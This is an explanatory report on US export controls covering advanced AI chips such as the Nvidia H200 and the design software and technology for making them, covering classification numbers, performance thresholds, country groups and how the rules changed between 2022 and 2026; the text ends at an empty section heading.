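# US Export Controls on the Software and Technology for Making Advanced AI Chips

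## How US export law classifies chips, software and technology

The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips and of the software and technical information that engineers use to design and manufacture them. These controls appear in separate entries of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern civilian and "dual-use" items, meaning items with both commercial and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Weapons mostly fall under separate rules run by the State Department.

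The EAR cover exports, which leave the United States; reexports, which go from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change the user or use of an item within a single foreign country. Emailing a design file to an office abroad is an export, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as one (a "deemed export"). An in-country transfer need not involve any movement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS treats a data center's switch from a permitted to a prohibited use of its chips as a transfer that needs authorization.

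### The list and its numbers

BIS lists the items it controls in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first character is a digit for the field, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers, or 5 for telecommunications and information security. The second is a letter for the type of item: A for finished goods and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as drawings, process recipes and know-how.

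The Nvidia H200, a data-center processor for training and running AI models, falls under 3A090. The software for developing or producing it falls under 3D001, and the technology for doing so under 3E001. A server built around H200s falls either under 4A090, with its software and technology under 4D090 and 4E001, or under another product entry's ".z" paragraph, which covers items containing chips this powerful. One product line can therefore involve half a dozen ECCNs, and a license for one does not automatically cover the others.

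The third character of a classification number, such as the first 0 in 3A090, does not reliably show why BIS controls an item. By convention, a 0 there normally indicates national security. But the 3A090 entry in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) gives only two reasons for control, regional stability and anti-terrorism. Anyone classifying a chip has to read the "License Requirements" box inside the entry rather than infer the reasons from the number.

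### Six questions, in order

An exporter works through the same sequence for any transfer.

1. Is the item subject to the EAR at all? Nearly everything located in the United States is, and so is a US-origin item wherever it has ended up. A foreign-made item comes in if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content, or if its maker used specified US software, technology or equipment (the "foreign direct product rule"). Published information is outside.
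2. What is its ECCN? An item that is subject to the EAR but appears nowhere on the list gets the label EAR99, and most EAR99 items travel freely.
3. Which reasons for control does the ECCN carry?
4. Do those reasons require a license for this destination or this recipient? For most items the exporter looks up the country in a grid, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 738*, better known as the Commerce Country Chart. An X where the country's row meets the relevant column means that the exporter needs a license. If the boxes are empty, the exporter can usually ship without one, but, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* points out, has to check first for restrictions on particular end uses and end users, which apply on top of the chart.
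5. If a license is needed, does a license exception apply? An exception is a standing permission to ship without applying, provided the shipment meets its conditions.
6. If no exception applies, how will BIS review the application?

Much confusion about chip controls comes from mixing up the fourth and sixth questions, whether a license is required and which review policy applies. A license requirement means only that someone must apply, while the review policy determines how likely BIS is to approve the application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something is wrong with the deal. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an unusual case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Several policies can apply to one application, and under the general provisions in its *Control Policy*, BIS issues the license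 only if the application passes all of them.

### Which chips fall under 3A090

The entry has three paragraphs. The first two turn on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, and on how much of it the designer has packed into each square millimeter of silicon. The basic operation in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C. With MacTOPS as the number of these a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, the formula is:

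TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies, and the result is summed over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations. TPP is therefore the datasheet's operations per second (in trillions) times the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

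The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies, counting only dies made with a non-planar transistor process.

| Paragraph | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
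| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter |

Now the H200. Nvidia's datasheet advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Those figures assume sparsity, a trick in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The regulation uses the rate for dense matrices, without the trick, which is half as much:

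- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip is much slower, per bit as well as per operation, at 32 and 64 bits, so 15,832 is its TPP. That fits a figure in the press. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), TechCrunch equated 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 each. (The H100 is the H200's predecessor. It has the same processor and less memory.)

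The H200's logic die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Its total processing performance and performance density are both roughly 3.3 times the 3A090.a thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. The two ratios are nearly equal because 4,800 ÷ 5.92 is 811 square millimeters, almost exactly the size of the H200's die, which is close to the largest that current lithography machines can print in one piece.

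The H200 would fall under 3A090.a on TPP alone. The density test exists for smaller chips. If a designer cut the H200 into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but 3A090.a would still cover it because its density would still be 19.4. The designer would have to cut the chip into ten pieces, with a TPP of 1,583 each, to get below the floor of 1,600 and out of both paragraphs. Ten such pieces could in principle do the same arithmetic as one H200, but connecting them would use more power and add time spent moving data between them.

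Paragraphs 3A090.a and .b exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. This exclusion covers most gaming hardware but not the most powerful graphics cards. Paragraph 3A090.c covers memory only when it is not already packaged with a logic chip whose main job is processing. The high-bandwidth memory inside a finished H200 is therefore part of a 3A090.a chip, while the same memory stack shipped separately to China is a 3A090.c item.

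### The reasons for control

Most of the familiar reasons for control are based on international agreements. National security controls largely follow the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. When the members change their list, BIS changes its own to match. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, for example, revised national security entries in every category of the Commerce Control List. Controls on chemical and biological items follow lists agreed in the Australia Group, and most controls on nuclear-related items follow those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When an American exporter needs a license on one of these grounds, a German or Japanese competitor usually needs one too.

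The stated purpose of regional stability controls is to protect the military balance in a region. The test for license applications, set out in the eCFR's *Regional stability* section (§ 742.6), is whether the export could contribute to a country's military capabilities "in a manner that would alter or destabilize a region's military balance". According to paragraph (d), only the United States currently maintains these controls, although it seeks cooperation from like-minded countries.

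The chip rules stretch the idea of regional stability. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* (2022) says the first of them departed from earlier practice by being unilateral, targeting one country, and covering essentially commercial goods several stages earlier in the supply chain than the usual targets. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had described the goal for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which is a broader aim than stopping a particular weapon from destabilizing a region. BIS probably chose regional stability as the legal ground because it let the agency act at once, without persuading the other members of a multilateral group, and decide for itself which countries to cover.

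The 3A090 entry takes its license destinations from special paragraphs in § 742.6(a)(6), which cover advanced chips and the related software and technology, instead of from the Country Chart's two ordinary regional stability columns. Column 1 requires a license for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Column 2 requires one everywhere except India and the Wassenaar countries in Country Group A:1. If 3A090 used Column 1, every H200 sold to Germany would need a license. An exporter who checked only these columns would get the wrong answer about where a license is required.

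The anti-terrorism control applies to all of 3A090, whatever the chip's performance, and works in the usual way, through a column of the chart, AT Column 1. It is the most basic control on the list, and some entries carry no other. One is 3B992, which covers much of the ordinary equipment for inspecting and testing chips. The control affects only exports to the handful of states that the US government treats as supporters of terrorism. An application to export an H200 to Iran has to satisfy both this control and the regional stability control.

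### Country groups and what they do to an H200

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. A country can belong to several.

| Group | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement | Germany, Japan |
| A:5 | Allies and partners with the easiest treatment | Japan, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| A:6 | Partners with somewhat less | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
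| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia, Vietnam |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Israel |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea |
| E | Terrorism-supporting states and unilateral embargoes | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

The chip rules treat Macau as though it were in D:5, although it is not. The groups usually matter mainly for the fifth question, whether an exception is available, but in the chip rules they also determine the fourth, whether a license is needed.

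Since 19 November 2026, the regional stability requirement for a 3A090.a chip such as the H200 has covered destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is not covered because it is in A:6 as well as D:4. BIS also adds some countries by name. Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil are in none of the three D groups, and Singapore is in A:6, but all five are now covered because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high.

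In July 2026 BIS (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates out of D:4 and into A:5, but the license requirement still applies because the agency named the country separately in the chip rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an exception there for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

Four shipments of H200s show that the license requirement and the review policy can vary separately. The review standards are taken from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and, for Malaysia, from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

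- To a Japanese company in Japan: no license, unless a rule on end use or end users applies.
- To a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia: license required, presumption of approval.
- To a Malaysian company in Malaysia: license required, case-by-case review. If the buyer's ultimate parent were American, the exporter could ship without a license and file monthly reports to BIS.
- To a Chinese company in China: license required. BIS reviews the application case by case, because the H200 is below a performance ceiling that the agency set in January 2026. Pillsbury (2026) gives that ceiling as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second; the H200 has 15,832 and 4,800. A more powerful chip would face a presumption of denial.

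Whether an exporter needs a license can depend on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered, as well as where the buyer is located. If the Japanese buyer in the first example had a parent company headquartered in Beijing, the exporter would need a license. This headquarters test appears throughout the chip rules.

License exceptions are of little use for exporting the H200. BIS created two for advanced chips below the top tier, Notified Advanced Computing and Advanced Computing Authorized. They cover 3A090.a chips only if the maker did not design or market them for data centers, and the H200 is a data-center chip. The November rule abolished two other exceptions, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. It kept Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which covers certain transfers during the development and production of chips.

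### The rules in date order

BIS built this system in steps, and later rules often rewrote earlier ones.

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed the first controls on advanced AI chips and on computers that contain them.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect from 17 November that year, brought in the present 3A090.a and .b and the .z paragraphs.
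- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory as 3A090.c.
- January 2025: BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world; in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the agency announced that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported.
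- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips up to the level of the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: the Remote Access Rule, in effect from 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, returned to a list of named destinations and added controls on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

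## Which files and programs are controlled: the design package of one AI chip

Nvidia designs the H200, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, so much of Nvidia's work leaves the company as files. Architects write a specification, which sets how many arithmetic units the chip has and how data reaches them. Engineers turn the specification into circuit code, which describes the logic in a language such as Verilog. Design tools convert the code into a layout file, which gives the shape and position of every transistor and wire. TSMC derives mask data from the layout, makes the masks (the stencils that pattern each layer of the chip) and processes the silicon using its own recipe. Test programs then sort working chips from defective ones, and a driver lets a computer use the finished chip.

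The chip's own number, 3A090, applies to none of these. Most of them fall under 3D001 or 3E001.

### The two entries for the chip

Entry 3D001 covers software "specially designed" for the development or production of listed products, including everything in 3A090. Entry 3E001 covers technology for the development or production of most controlled electronics, including 3A090 chips, "according to the General Technology Note", which limits the control to the most important information.

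Both entries are older than the AI chip controls. When BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, it extended the existing 3D001, 3E001 and 4E001 to the new chips and computers and added only one new software entry, 4D090, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) explained. 3E001 therefore lists five reasons for control, two of which, missile technology and nuclear nonproliferation, apply to other electronics in the entry, such as detonator components. The references to 3A090 in the two headings are the same in the January 2025 Federal Register (2025) text and the August 2026 eCFR list.

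Whether a file counts as software or technology depends on what it contains. The EAR define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or convert into executable form. Technology is information in any form, including drawings, spoken advice and computer-aided design files. A layout file is technology because it only describes shapes, even though it opens in a program.

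### Development, production and use

Under the EAR, "development" means every stage before serial production, such as design research, design data, layouts, prototypes and pilot runs. "Production" includes product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance. "Use" means "operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing", and BIS takes the "and" literally, so information must cover all six activities to count as "use" technology.

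Neither 3D001 nor 3E001 covers the use of a chip, so instructions for running an H200 fall outside both, even though the chip itself needs a license for many destinations.

Under the EAR, modifying an existing item creates a new one, and information for the modification is development or production technology for that new item. Suppose a company sells a data-center chip with some cores switched off to keep it below the 3A090 thresholds. A two-page guide to switching them back on would be 3E001 technology, even though it would look like a user manual.

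### Which technology is "required"

Under the General Technology Note, BIS controls only technology "required" for the controlled item, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance. The EAR give the example of a product that BIS controls if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. With techniques A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach only 399 megahertz. Adding D and E lets it reach 400 or more. Only D and E are "required", even though the product also needs A, B and C.

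Nvidia's own chips show how this might work for 3A090. Nearly all their AI computing power comes from units called tensor cores. The 16-bit speed is the number of cores, times the multiply-accumulates each performs per clock cycle, times two, times the clock rate. Nvidia's published specifications give roughly these figures:

| Chip (year announced) | Tensor cores | Multiply-accumulates per core per cycle | Clock (GHz) | TPP | Performance density |
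|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 640 | 64 | 1.53 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 432 | 256 | 1.41 | 4,992 | 6.0 |
| H200 (2023) | 528 | 512 | 1.83 | 15,832 | 19.4 |

The V100 falls outside 3A090. Its TPP is above the floor of 1,600, but its density is below the 3.2 that 3A090 requires for a chip with that TPP. The A100 just exceeds the main thresholds in 3A090.a, a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92. What Nvidia knew in 2017 corresponds roughly to A, B and C. The later tensor core, which does eight times as much per cycle as the V100's, and the circuits that supply it with data correspond to D and E. The H200 also contains video decoders and a standard interface to the host computer, but these add nothing to its TPP, so their design files, taken alone, are probably not "required".

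This helps an exporter only with files that it can separate from the tensor cores' design, because the complete layout and the complete circuit code both contain the cores. Under the General Technology Note, technology required for a controlled product also stays controlled when a company uses it for an uncontrolled one. If Nvidia reused the H200's tensor core in a small gaming chip, the core's design would remain controlled under 3E001.

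A file that falls outside 3E001 may still be controlled. Entry 3E002 covers other technology for processor cores with certain features, such as the ability to produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per cycle. The V100 produces thousands. Its core design probably falls under 3E002 if a graphics processor counts as a "microprocessor" for that entry, which is open to argument.

### When software is "specially designed"

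BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe the definition of this phrase as "catch and release". The catch is wide. It covers software whose development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function, and also software for use in or with a product on the control list. Six releases then let items out, and meeting one is enough. One of them protects earlier government rulings and another covers screws, washers and similar parts. The remaining four can matter to a chip designer:

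- The software has the same function and performance as software used with a product that is already in production and is either unlisted or subject only to the anti-terrorism control.
- Its developer wrote it knowing that it would serve both controlled products and products of that lesser kind.
- Its developer wrote it for general purposes, with no particular product in mind.
- Its developer wrote it only for products of the lesser kind.

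The last three releases depend on what the developer knew, which an exporter has to prove with documents from the time of development. For the release covering products already in production, BIS disregards why the developer originally made the item but requires its function and performance to stay the same. A civilian aircraft's fuel pump still qualifies if it is reshaped only to fit inside a military aircraft, but not if its performance changes.

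A company that cannot tell whether an item is specially designed may ask BIS for a ruling. BIS can rule that it is not, but only if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree.

Most general-purpose chip design tools fall outside 3D001 because their vendors write them for any customer and any chip, but other entries cover many of them.

### What the entries leave out

The most important exclusion is for published information. Under § 734.7, the EAR do not cover technology or software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, if the author intends to publish it.

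The EAR's exclusion for published material has no performance limit. In 2017 Nvidia released the circuit code for a small AI accelerator, NVDLA, as open source. If it did the same with the H200, that code would fall outside the EAR for Chinese and American readers alike. The H200's files remain subject to the EAR because Nvidia keeps them secret, which it has strong commercial reasons to do. The exclusion does matter for academic work, since a professor may publish a new multiplier design without asking whether it would fit into a 3A090 chip.

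A note in the eCFR also exempts technology for certain chips that use a process of 0.130 micrometers (130 nanometers) or larger and have no more than three layers of metal wiring. TSMC makes the H200 in a process it calls 4N, which is two decades newer, and the chip has many more layers. The exemption would not cover technology for a plain 3A090 chip anyway, because it applies only to some chips in entry 3A001 and to the .z items there. A .z item has to meet the 3A090 thresholds, which is hardly possible at 130 nanometers, so that part of the exemption covers almost nothing.

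Another note deals with process design kits, the software packages that give chip designers the rules for a foundry's manufacturing process. Entry 3E001 applies to a kit only if the kit includes libraries that implement functions or technologies for items in 3A001. The note does not mention 3A090, so a kit for 4N does not fall under 3E001 just because a customer could use it to design an H200-class chip.

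### The matching entries for servers

Entry 4D090 covers software specially designed or modified for the development or production of 4A090 computers, which contain 3A090 chips. The words "or modified" make it somewhat broader than 3D001. Entry 4E001 covers technology for the development, production or use of controlled computers. A complete service manual for an H200 server, from installation to refurbishing, could therefore need a license even though the equivalent manual for the chip alone would not.

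Server makers also need Nvidia's guides on how to power, cool and connect the H200. These guides explain how to install and operate the chip, but they are also technology for developing the server, so 4E001 probably covers them.

The usual eight-chip H200 server may not be a 4A090 computer. As Mondaq noted, 4A090 covers only computers "not elsewhere specified", and the older entry 4A003 specifies any computer whose "adjusted peak performance" exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. This measure multiplies 64-bit speed by 0.9 for processors that count as vector processors and by 0.3 for others. An H200 performs 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so eight perform 272 trillion, which gives 245 or 82 weighted teraflops. Both exceed 70, so the server falls under 4A003.z. A four-chip server would score 122 or 41, so its classification would depend on which weight applies. Software for 4A003.z servers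 falls under 4D001 instead of 4D090, and the software and technology are also subject to a national security control.

### Reasons for control, entry by entry

| Software or technology for | Entries | National security | Regional stability | Anti-terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a or .b chip, such as the H200 | 3D001, 3E001 | None | Listed destinations | Column 1 |
| 3A090.c memory | 3D001, 3E001 | None | D:5 countries and Macau | Column 1 |
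| 3A001.z chip | 3D001, 3E001 | Column 1 | Listed destinations | Column 1 |
| 4A090 server | 4D090, 4E001 | None | Listed destinations | Column 1 |
| 4A003.z server above 70 weighted teraflops | 4D001, 4E001 | Column 1 | Listed destinations | Column 1 |

The "listed destinations" are the same as for the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the requirements for the five countries BIS added in November also cover related software and technology. Older copies of the list may still show a worldwide requirement for 3A090.a software, as the eCFR did in August 2026, although its row for technology was already limited to the D groups. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the worldwide requirement. 3A090 technology leaving China or another D:5 country can still need a license for any destination.

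National security Column 1, which covers every country except Canada, makes the biggest practical difference. A chip belongs in 3A001.z if it meets the 3A090 thresholds and also fits one of the descriptions in 3A001, most of which are older. One example is a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the customer configures) that meets those thresholds and has more than 700 digital inputs and outputs.

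This makes little difference for exports to China, which need a license anyway; BIS only applies an additional review standard. For Japan, it changes whether a license is needed. Nvidia can email the H200's circuit code to a Japanese engineering firm without one, as long as the firm has no Chinese parent and no end-use rule applies. The maker of the gate array would need a license, or an exception, to do the same.

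The technology is also under tighter control than the chip. In April 2024 BIS added national security controls to the .z items. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) lists 3A001.z under Column 2 of those controls, from which most allies are exempt. A German customer might be able to receive the gate array without a license, but not its design files.

Entry 3E002 is controlled for national security under Column 1, but it excludes anything already in 3E001. If the V100's core design falls under 3E002, sending it to Japan requires a license or a license exception, while sending the core design of the much more powerful H200 requires neither. This is probably because 3E002 follows the Wassenaar list and the 3A090 controls do not.

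### Sorting the H200's files

The classifications below assume that each item is in the United States and, except for the paper, unpublished.

| Part of the package | Likely entry | Reason | Doubtful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture specification | 3E001 | Design data for the features that produce the chip's TPP | No |
| Circuit code | 3E001 | Design data that includes the tensor cores | Slightly: possibly 3D001 |
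| Layout file | 3E001 | "Layouts" appear in the definition of development | No |
| Mask data | 3E001 | Information for manufacturing the chip | Yes: possible national security control |
| Process recipe | 3E001 | Information for manufacturing the chip | Yes: perhaps not "required" |
| Test program | 3D001 | Testing is part of production | No |
| Custom design script | 3D001 | Software for developing the chip | Yes: a release may apply |
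| Driver | 5D992 or 5D002 | Runs the chip and contains encryption | Yes: possibly a .z item |
| User manual | EAR99 | Covers operation, not development or production | Slightly: depends on the contents |
| Published paper | None | Outside the EAR | No |

Whether circuit code counts as a program or a description of hardware makes little practical difference, because the complete code for an H200 is controlled for the same two reasons either way. Engineers can run the code in a simulator before any chip exists, as they would a program, but its purpose is to describe hardware.

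The label matters more for mask data. TSMC's 4N process prints some layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the masks for those layers are controlled under 3B001.q in the eCFR. Information for producing such masks is controlled under 3E001 for national security reasons (NS Column 1), so sending the EUV mask data to a Japanese mask maker might need a license even though sending the layout file would not. The counterargument is that an EUV mask is controlled because of its special reflective blank, to which the pattern data contributes nothing, so the data is only technology for the chip. An exporter could reasonably want BIS to settle the point before sending anything.

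It is debatable whether the process recipe is "required", because it is a general manufacturing method. TSMC makes phone processors as well as AI chips in its 4-nanometer processes. Under the definition, a technique shared among products can still be "required". But the A100 crossed the 3A090.a thresholds in an older 7-nanometer process, so an exporter could argue that TSMC's newer recipe is not peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. However, the definition also covers technology responsible for *exceeding* the thresholds, and Nvidia could not have fitted three times the A100's computing power into a chip of about the same size without the newer process. This second argument seems stronger. Nvidia may never hold the full recipe, which belongs to TSMC, but the question matters for TSMC's factory in Arizona.

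A design script might search the layout for wires at risk of overheating. If the engineers already use the same script, unchanged, on a gaming chip subject only to the anti-terrorism control, the release for products in production may apply. However, that release concerns software used "in or with" a product, so it may not fit a design script, which works on the product's drawings. If the engineers have records showing that the script was always meant for both chips, the release for dual-purpose development is safer to rely on. A script useful only for arranging the H200's tensor cores stays in 3D001.

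It is less clear whether the user manual is controlled if it covers more than how to operate the chip. A chapter on designing a circuit board around the chip could fall under 4E001, as could Nvidia's guides for server makers. If Nvidia posts the manual publicly, with no limits on passing it on, the controls don't apply to it.

### Software that runs on the chip

A driver operates the H200, so 3D001 does not cover it. The driver is instead classified for its role in encryption. The H200 can encrypt data it exchanges with the host processor, a feature Nvidia sells as "confidential computing", and the driver helps set up the encrypted connection. Encryption software has its own entries in Category 5. Entry 5D002 carries national security and special encryption controls, while 5D992, for mass-market products, ordinarily carries only the anti-terrorism control.

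Both entries, 5D002 and 5D992, have a .z paragraph. According to a note under 3A090 in the eCFR, classification in a .z paragraph depends on whether an item incorporates a 3A090 chip or otherwise meets the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. That test makes sense for a server but is hard to apply to a program, which contains no chip and has no TPP. The most natural interpretation is that 5D002.z and 5D992.z cover encryption software for hardware at that level, which would include the H200's driver. A narrower interpretation would limit them to software already installed on such hardware. Nvidia's Linux driver is even harder to classify because one package supports both gaming cards and data-center chips. Under the note, a chip that 3A090 excludes, such as a modest gaming processor, cannot make software a .z item.

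The .z label would bring the driver under the same regional stability control as the chip. Data centers need new drivers regularly, and an update for a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia could then need a license. The November rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies also covers .z items and associated software, according to National Law Review, so the supplier could need a license wherever those data centers are.

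Offering the driver as a free download does not by itself take it outside the EAR. Software counts as published only if people may pass it on freely, and Nvidia's license terms restrict redistribution. Even published encryption software in 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is also public and meets some further conditions.

Trained AI models also run on the chip. Entry 4E091 used to cover the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most powerful models, but the November rule deleted that entry, Holland & Knight reported.

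## Sending the package to a company in China

Suppose a chip designer headquartered in Shenzhen offers to buy the right to make its own version of the H200. Nvidia would have to send it the architecture specification, circuit code and layout file, all of which fall under 3E001. Nvidia has little commercial reason to agree, since it would be creating a competitor, but the example shows how BIS treats know-how sent to China, the country it had in mind when it wrote the chip controls.

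### What requires the license

The license requirement comes from § 742.6(a)(6)(iii). The version in the eCFR of June 2026 lists 3A090.a chips together with the 3D001 software and 3E001 technology for them. The November rule narrowed the requirement's reach, but the requirement still covers China, so the change did not affect the Shenzhen company.

The anti-terrorism control on 3E001 does not apply to this export, because the US government does not treat China as a supporter of terrorism. If BIS dropped the regional stability control, Nvidia could send the files to Shenzhen without a license, unless the recipient was on a restricted list or planned a prohibited end use.

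Nvidia would file its application electronically, and BIS would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. An application to export technology needs a letter of explanation that names the parties and states where they will use the technology, what they will make with it and in what volume. In an honest letter, Nvidia would tell BIS that a Chinese company intended to produce a chip with more than three times the computing power that triggers the strictest category of control.

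BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. The rule's history since 2022 helps explain why, and why the H200 itself gets more lenient treatment.

### October 2022: the first control

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, saying in its announcement that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* similarly describes the aim as limiting China's "military and surveillance capabilities". It also quotes Jake Sullivan, whose call for the largest possible lead accompanied the rule. He said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying only to stay a couple of generations ahead, and he thought that this was no longer enough.

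The regional stability requirement at first named only China, and from the outset it covered software and technology as well as chips.

The rule also covered unwritten know-how. It barred US citizens, residents and companies from supporting Chinese factories that make certain advanced chips, even when the items involved were not subject to the EAR. An American process engineer could therefore break the law by advising such a factory in Shanghai, even without bringing any American documents.

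The original 3A090 definition covered only chips that met two thresholds. One was 4,800 for computing power, which is still in use, and the other was 600 gigabytes per second for the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections on its A100 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the slower chip in China as the A800.

For about a year, Nvidia could ship the A800 to China without a license because the chip was outside 3A090. But the A800 had the same tensor cores as the A100, so under the General Technology Note the design of those cores was probably still 3E001 technology, which needed a license for China.

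### October 2023: new thresholds and more countries

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and introduced performance density, which brought the A800 and its successor, the H800, into 3A090. Because 3D001 and 3E001 refer to 3A090 by number, this automatically extended the software and technology controls too. For example, files about only the A800's slower connections could now fall under 3E001 if they were "required" for the chip's computing performance, though most of them probably were not.

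BIS again gave military reasons for the controls, linking high-end chips to the development of AI for military uses in a press release quoted in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). It also promised to "shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". One of those pathways ran through other countries, so BIS extended the regional stability requirement beyond China to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, leaving out the allies and partners in A:5 and A:6. Law firms' counts of the added countries differ slightly. The same article lists 24 in D:1 and D:4 and 22 in D:5, while Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) gives a total of 43.

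The change extended the license requirements for software and technology, as well as chips, to all these destinations. Before it, Nvidia did not need a regional stability license to send the H200's files to a Vietnamese design firm with no Chinese owner, but afterwards it did.

The review policy for Chinese companies remained a presumption of denial for both chips and files. In the takeaways of an article on the April 2024 corrections, Mondaq reports that BIS had moved applications for 3A090 chips to case-by-case review, but later in the article it describes a continuing presumption of denial. The later description must be right for chips like the H200, because otherwise the January 2026 rule would have had nothing to change.

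### January 2026: the door opens for some chips

President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect with a rule published on 15 January 2026. The rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review if they were already on sale in the United States by then and had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

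The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS named, comes much closer. AMD's published figure of about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives the chip a TPP of about 20,900, less than one percent under the ceiling, and its memory bandwidth is 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have set the limits just above the MI325X's specifications.

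The requirement that the chip already be on sale stops Nvidia from designing a new chip for China to fit just under the limit, as it did with the A800.

An applicant has to accept several conditions:

- It reports how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers. It certifies that exports will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users.
- Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau stay at or below 50% of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
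- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tests the chips there before export. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, which it chooses itself.
- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot rent the chips remotely. The applicant also lists remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- The transaction does not breach the rules on military and other prohibited end uses.

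Without the certification, or a commitment to provide it before export, the application goes back to a presumption of denial.

Even for eligible chips, the looser policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reexports from a country such as Singapore still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned firms in third countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China. BIS did not list the tariff among its rule's conditions, although some press accounts describe it as one.

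### Whether the opening covers the design files

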